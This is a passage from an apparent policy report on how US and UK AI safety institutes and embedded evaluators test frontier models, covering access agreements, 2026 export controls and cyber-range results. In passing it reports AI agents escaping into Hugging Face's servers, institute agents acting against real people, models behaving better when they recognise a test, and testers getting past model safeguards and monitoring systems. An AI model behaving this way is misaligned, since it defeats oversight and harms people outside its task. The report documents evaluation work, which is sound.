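3. CAISI runs its tests, in a classified environment if the work requires one.
4. Evaluators from other parts of government may join in, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.
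5. CAISI and the developer share information, and the developer may improve its product. NIST calls such improvements "voluntary".

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements of this kind in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. One purpose of the agreements is now to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A developer that submits a model for safety testing therefore also helps officials judge how far ahead of China the United States is. This may bother CAISI's foreign partners, even if American companies don't mind.

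By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not been released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable rate for a small office. Readers can't tell from the total how thorough the tests were or how many took place before release, and NIST did not name the models.

NIST also leaves out several terms that would matter in a dispute. It doesn't specify a minimum testing period, which models a developer must submit, who may publish the results, or what happens if CAISI finds something alarming a week before launch. Even removing safeguards seems to be optional, since NIST says only that developers do it "frequently". The full agreements may settle some of these points.

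UK AISI's newer partnerships, with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, are closer to research contracts. The Google DeepMind agreement covers joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and gives the institute's researchers access to the company's models and data. An institute can learn more about how a company builds its models from such work than from two weeks of testing.

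### The joint tests of 2024

For their first two joint tests, the British and American institutes had access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and to OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared their findings.

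In most cases, the American testers got past the Sonnet safeguards they tried, and the model gave answers it should have refused. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic alone decided to release the model anyway. The decision was defensible, because a model with limited dangerous knowledge can do only limited harm even when its safeguards fail.

The institutes published their report on Sonnet about four weeks after the model's release, and their report on o1 about two weeks after that model's release. They warned that their time and resources had been limited. Still, the reports were detailed, and the two governments published them under their own names. Outsiders have learned much less about most of the 40 evaluations that CAISI counted by 2026.

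### What access has changed

The clearest benefit so far is that companies have fixed flaws in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the two institutes had found. OpenAI fixed security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, within one business day of CAISI's report. After one attack on the filters around its models exposed a deeper problem, Anthropic restructured that part of its defences. At both companies, the testers had worked with the engineers for months and had seen details that ordinary customers cannot see.

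These repairs are improvements, and the institutes probably found some of the flaws before criminals did. They also suited the companies, which wanted secure products and got skilled testing for free. Cases where access worked against a developer's interests are harder to find. There is no clear public example of a company postponing a release because of what an institute found under one of these agreements. The restrictions on American models in the summer of 2026 came from a different kind of government pressure.

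The lack of such a case has at least two possible explanations. The institutes may have found nothing serious enough to justify a delay, which was plausible in 2024 but is less plausible now that models can attack corporate networks. Or they may have raised serious concerns in private and lost the argument. The published record isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, so institutes have good reason to state how often they advised a developer to wait and whether it did, even if they give no details.

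### Late access, short access and no access

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, almost six months later, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly. The institute was new, and some of the delay may have come from arguments over how to hand over a valuable model safely. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes were both testing unreleased models, so the developers kept their promise, but late.

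Timing remains a problem even where companies cooperate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late:

- A company may use a model internally long before it sells it, and some of the worst failures could happen then.
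- Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo's main example is the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. That happened during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. This limit on testing applies to the institutes as much as to private evaluators.

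Some developers have no agreement. By May 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with five companies. Meta and Amazon were not among them, though both had signed the White House and Seoul commitments. Both have worked with an outside evaluator, however. METR lists them with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. The gap is larger for Chinese developers. CAISI and UK AISI can download their open-weight models only once they are public, which is too late to suggest fixes before release.

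Governments can also interrupt access that a company is willing to give, as UK AISI found during its 17-day wait in September 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers began to give private evaluators a kind of access that the institutes' published agreements do not describe. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so they could verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access.

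Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

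OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four organisations, each with its own task. Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking the company's internal tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

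The table compares the terms with what NIST has published about CAISI's agreements.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | What the evaluator sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, with five American developers | Not published | Models before and after release, frequently with reduced safeguards | Not published |
| METR at Anthropic (study of AI research, August to October 2026) | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use; about fifteen interviews | Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
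| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training versions, training data, flagged behaviour, researchers | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

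Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The ban on results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because internal use is the stage outsiders know least about.

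NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept the accord, which calls only for independent auditors, but it has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step.

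Apollo's terms include a rule that would be useful elsewhere because it lets Apollo tell readers where the gaps in its evidence are. Apollo's staff may publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and describe how it limits the conclusions.

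### What redactions do to a finding

METR's first long study inside Anthropic shows how much such gaps can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. They considered this estimate highly uncertain, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

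METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are therefore more serious than they would be for a simple measurement, because other experts might have reached a different conclusion but cannot see the redacted evidence.

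Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, replied a week later that the company would not give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reasoning is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research could do harm in the wrong hands and a parliamentary committee is not set up to keep technical secrets.

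Critics doubt that METR could act as a check even if every page were published. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The comparison with bank supervisors also fails, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

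METR's funding is less of a concern. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of the company's models, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has also published findings unfavorable to the companies that hosted it. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and that autumn a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports new vulnerabilities in both systems. But an evaluator that wants to return next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as an institute does.

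Companies take on a security risk when they give outsiders access to their models. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Attackers seeking an unreleased model might still find a small non-profit easier to breach than the model's developer.

A government institute such as UK AISI could do some of what neither METR nor Parliament can. UK AISI has staff who could understand the redacted evidence, and it already handles secrets from companies and the intelligence services. It could read METR's full report, check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and publish a one-page verdict without revealing anything to a competitor. In the letter, White praises Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI but does not offer the institute the report.

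## The United States in 2026: voluntary testing under the security agencies

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. CAISI was the obvious American office to deal with it, because the Commerce Department had made the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. By August, however, the NSA had the leading role in judging such models, and CAISI had lost two directors. The Commerce Department had also forced two models off the market and then let them return.

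### Two directors and an abandoned draft

The White House was already taking a closer interest in CAISI. According to a report by The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to manage it jointly: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

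The centre also got a new director that month, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who held the post for four days. The White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Testing a former employer's products is a conflict of interest, but governments often handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of particular decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February.

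Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*) and then worked for nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. In a May statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), he welcomed CAISI's new access agreements and called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of those agreements from its website that month without explanation.

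Fall resigned in July. According to ExecutiveGov, a department official indicated that his appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order on frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls this version "scaled-back". But *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is almost identical to a leaked draft, except that it cuts the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

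### What the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. For example, it directs agencies to harden federal networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws.

Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury, the defence department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Its provisions on models are as follows:

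- *Clause (a)*: The agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
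- *Clause (b)(i)*: Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
- *Clause (b)(ii)*: Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- *Clause (b)(iii)*: Developers and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
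- *Clause (c)*: Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. This delay has a sensible purpose, since another part of the order deals with helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, in some cases with covered models.

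The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet it, although CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons. Section 3 also has no provision for what happens if the agencies decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

NIST has a small role. The three departments had to consult it about the design of the scheme, but clause (a) does not include it among the bodies the NSA director must consult. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies in charge of such work. That is a reasonable choice for testing hacking ability, because the NSA itself breaks into foreign networks. But CAISI had spent nearly two years learning how to work with the companies, and the order makes little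 use of that experience.

One sentence of clause (a) is also badly drafted. It leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, that means only the decision on where to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include the decision on whether a particular model meets it. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, thought it covered the decision on when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The NSA director is powerful on any of these readings, but a developer that wanted to dispute a designation could not be sure from the order whose decision it was.

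### CAISI stops publishing, then starts again

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

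Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that publication helps other researchers build better tests and warns American businesses about insecure Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

The pause was short, at least for Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the results on 17 July. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and CAISI (2026) updated it on 12 August. In October CAISI also published its guidance on AI agents with the NSA and CISA. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change in November when it reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

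The complaint is fairer about American models, but the lack of published reports on those began earlier. CAISI's best-known evaluations before the pause were also of Chinese models, made by DeepSeek and Moonshot. The last detailed reports on American models that the centre contributed to appear to be those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, when it still had its old name. The June 2026 instruction therefore interrupted little of CAISI's public work on American models. It mattered more for what CAISI might have published next, because within three weeks the government had intervened in the release of three American models.

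### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos was mostly for vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Fable is its publicly accessible version (Brennan Center, 2026), so Fable's safeguards were very important. The Center for AI Safety accepts that the danger might justify government action if users could easily get past those safeguards.

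Three days after the release, Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, even if that person worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company blocked all its customers, including Americans, from using either model.

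The legal basis was weak. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the Commerce Department has said "potential access" to outputs that do not exist yet is not a release of technology. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category that would have covered model weights.

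A report from Amazon on a way round Fable's safeguards apparently prompted the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for relying on this report without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order requiring half a dozen offices to work out jointly how to assess such models.

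Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that CAISI researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It does not say when the first test took place, and it mentions only Fable. The claim suits Anthropic, and because CAISI has been silent, outsiders cannot check it against a report by the centre.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. The specialists may have given that opinion only after the restriction, Lutnick may have known something they didn't, or he may not have asked them. A short public report from CAISI could have shown which explanation was correct without revealing how to break the safeguards.

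In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and a few days later it lifted the controls altogether. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Lutnick linked the change to promises by Anthropic, including one to look actively for security problems and deal with them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. It sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

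The pressure therefore probably made Fable somewhat safer. But the institutes had helped companies repair similar flaws before, under access agreements and without withdrawing a product from customers.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a "limited preview" for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company wrote that it was doing so at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

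The agencies had not finished the framework meant to govern such cases. They reportedly completed it in early August, around the order's deadline, but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

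### A licence or a waiting period

The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system, and critics with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirm an earlier warning that the order would lead to compulsory approval. Londoño at the Cato Institute thinks the informal system may be worse than a formal one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs.

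BGR takes a milder view, calling the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" that imposes no new mandatory regulations. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the order could not lawfully have done more because it cites no statute that would support a permit scheme, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to run one without statutory backing.

That is a sound reading of the order, but the administration did not need the order to control a release. Clause (c) limits only the powers that Section 3 creates. Another section preserves each department's existing authority, so the Commerce Department could use export law without breaching the president's promise. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and a request was enough. When a company agrees to a request, a court has little to overturn.

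Still, neither case ended in a refusal. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its wider launch. If that remains typical, the system is closer to a waiting period than a licence. Whether this is so will become clearer when officials seriously object to a model or a developer declines to take part. The system could fairly be called voluntary if a company released a strong model outside the framework and suffered no reprisal, but the events of June give companies good reason not to try this.

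### How much needs to be secret

The administration justifies secrecy on national-security grounds but has not explained its reasoning in much detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The likely reasoning is that developers could train their models to do well or badly on a public test, and that criminals could learn from detailed results which model to use and what it could do for them.

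This is a good reason to classify the test questions, especially if they draw on flaws that the NSA knows about and the software's owners do not, but a less convincing reason to withhold every result. The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed how far the model got through an attack on a simulated company network, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit software flaws. CAISI and UK AISI published this four days before Moonshot's deadline for letting anyone download the model. If such results are too dangerous for hackers to see, the two institutes should not have published them.

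A defender could answer that a public warning about Kimi helps American companies protect themselves, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix its weaknesses without one. But because hundreds of millions of people may use the closed model, this justifies delaying disclosure only until the weaknesses are fixed.

Secrecy about the framework's rules is the hardest kind to defend. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal, or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. Developers need to know these things, and so do employees who might object to how their company is dealing with the government. The LessWrong post points out that most of the laboratories' staff lack security clearances and so could not read classified rules that affect their work.

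### Separating the threshold from the verdict

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, wants to keep the benchmark classified but divide the power over it. In its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so nobody outside the deciding agencies can catch a mistake. It proposes two changes:

1. The defence department would name federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Cleared government officials would still take the final decision, much as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services.
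2. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The second change would cost little and would make it harder to reward political friends with early access. The first would bring in more expertise, but less independence than the proposal suggests. These research centres do not take money from AI developers, which is an advantage over many private evaluators. But they depend on contracts with the defence department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that told the NSA it had misjudged a model would be contradicting part of its main customer.

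CAISI could do the same job from outside the defence department, and it already has agreements with the leading developers. It would need more than $10 million a year and a director the White House could not replace within a week.

### Closer to the White House

The autumn's changes have gone in the opposite direction. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems.

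Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre's findings could be softened to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

Both are possible, and CAISI badly lacked influence in June. But an informal reporting line is a poor way to get it, because outsiders cannot tell whether an official changed a finding or only read it. The risk is also greater while the centre publishes nothing on American models. If it published those results, as it did in 2024, the White House could still overrule it, but would have to do so openly.

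### British publication and allied access

UK AISI has been more open than CAISI about American models. It published its results on Mythos's hacking ability in the spring of 2026, and CAISI does not appear to have released anything comparable. UK AISI has also published new testing tools and the report on its own agents' attacks on real organisations. Although the institute works closely with GCHQ, the British government has so far not treated a general account of a model's hacking skills as too dangerous to publish.

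The comparison with UK AISI is limited because the institute also withholds methods and some findings, and British ministers do not have to decide whether to restrict their country's most valuable AI companies. A British report on an American model puts little pressure on the British government to act, but a similar American report could force a decision in Washington, which may be one reason officials there prefer to keep such reports private.

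This openness depends on access that the American government can interrupt. Taken literally, the June letter would have required Anthropic to have a licence before showing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a British tester. In September, UK AISI had a 17-day wait after a White House request to the companies. In the sequence in Section 3, "other trusted partners" come after the American agencies and may have to wait up to 30 days. UK AISI's wait would fit that sequence if officials count the British institute among those partners, but they may equally have acted outside the framework.

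Even two weeks matter, because testers often get a model only shortly before its launch. If a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends, an allied institute will be testing a product already on sale, too late to suggest fixes before release. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that cooperation between the two institutes continued through the summer, but Washington had no say over the release of that model, which is Chinese. For American models, an ally may still have to wait for the White House, under rules it may never have seen, even if it has negotiated good terms with the developer.

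## What the cybersecurity tests measure and have found

The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, but UK AISI and CAISI have described many of their own cyber tests. In most of them, the testers give a model access to a vulnerable computer system, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. The tests differ in how long the task is and how much of a real attack it covers.

### How the tests work

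In a *capture-the-flag* (CTF) challenge, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. A model can retrieve the flag only by finding the weakness and using it, so scoring is simple: the model either produces the text or doesn't. UK AISI has a suite of 96 short, self-contained tasks of this sort. For comparisons with older models it uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* groups by the experience a person would need:

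- *Technical non-expert* (18 tasks): a technical background but little knowledge of security, as a data analyst might have
- *Apprentice* (25 tasks): about one to three years in cybersecurity
- *Practitioner* (19 tasks): three to ten years
- *Expert* (8 tasks): ten years or more

The model gets several attempts at each task, usually five, and its score is the share that succeed.

CAISI has a similar set of 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. It also uses ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI gives the model the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, then awards credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to taking control of it. The benchmark measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, but not whether it could have found the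 flaw.

Short tasks test skills one at a time, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out longer attacks, testers use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model usually gets ten attempts, and the testers report the average number of steps it completed and how often it finished the whole attack.

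The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route to full control. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that a model which solves the range can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access.

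UK AISI also uses its results on short tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's results on all the tasks to estimate how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at that threshold was 16 minutes.

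Time horizons allow models from different years to be compared on one scale, but they share the limits of the short tasks. How long or difficult a task is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimates become less reliable as models improve. The institute also caps how much computing a model can use on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what recent models can do.

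### From apprentice to expert

In late 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level attempts. The rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and had reached 50% by the Trends Report of December 2025. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, though with a computing budget 20 times the one used for the apprentice tasks.

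The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 the institute's staff revised the figure to 4.7 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so the difference is large:

- Doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 times a year

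At the slower rate, time horizons would rise from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. At the faster rate, they would reach about an hour and a half after one year and nine hours after two. A government that planned for the slower rate would have its defences ready much too late if the faster rate was right.

Progress did not necessarily speed up in the three months between the estimates. The institute called its earlier estimate of eight months an upper bound, and the chart in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, when models could manage only tasks of less than ten minutes. The newer estimate gives more weight to recent, faster progress because it starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

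The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any single model. If the institute leaves one out, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Since METR uses its own tasks, the acceleration probably isn't just a result of the British institute's choice of tasks.

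Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the testers removed the budget cap. The institute could no longer precisely estimate the models' time horizons, because it had no tasks hard enough to make them fail. It also could not tell whether the results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

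### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The jump was clearer in the ranges. At the time of the Trends Report, models were still struggling with the second and third of nine flags in one of the institute's ranges. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

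Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement between versions of Mythos Preview still points to a risk in pre-deployment testing, because a developer may release a better version of a model under the same name after an institute has finished its tests.

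The institute responded by building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency. It had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests after its own agents acted against real people that summer. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

On 1 December AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to full control. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, never solved it.

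The Zero Energy result is the most important cyber result an institute has published, because the Astra models found routes in that nobody had put there. In the spring tests, the testers had left a way in for the models to find, which was the best reason to discount those results. The institute had disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results show what someone could do after getting past OpenAI's protections or stealing the models, not what an ordinary customer could do.

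*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) drew attention to how quickly models solved the test. A range that the best models solve every time can no longer show which of them is better, or how much the next one improves on them. Zero Energy may therefore not be useful for measuring frontier models for long, though it will still be useful for testing weaker ones.

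On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) agrees that Astra could put real systems at meaningful risk, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra therefore seems to have become much better at breaking in but not at going unnoticed, which matters on a network that people are monitoring.

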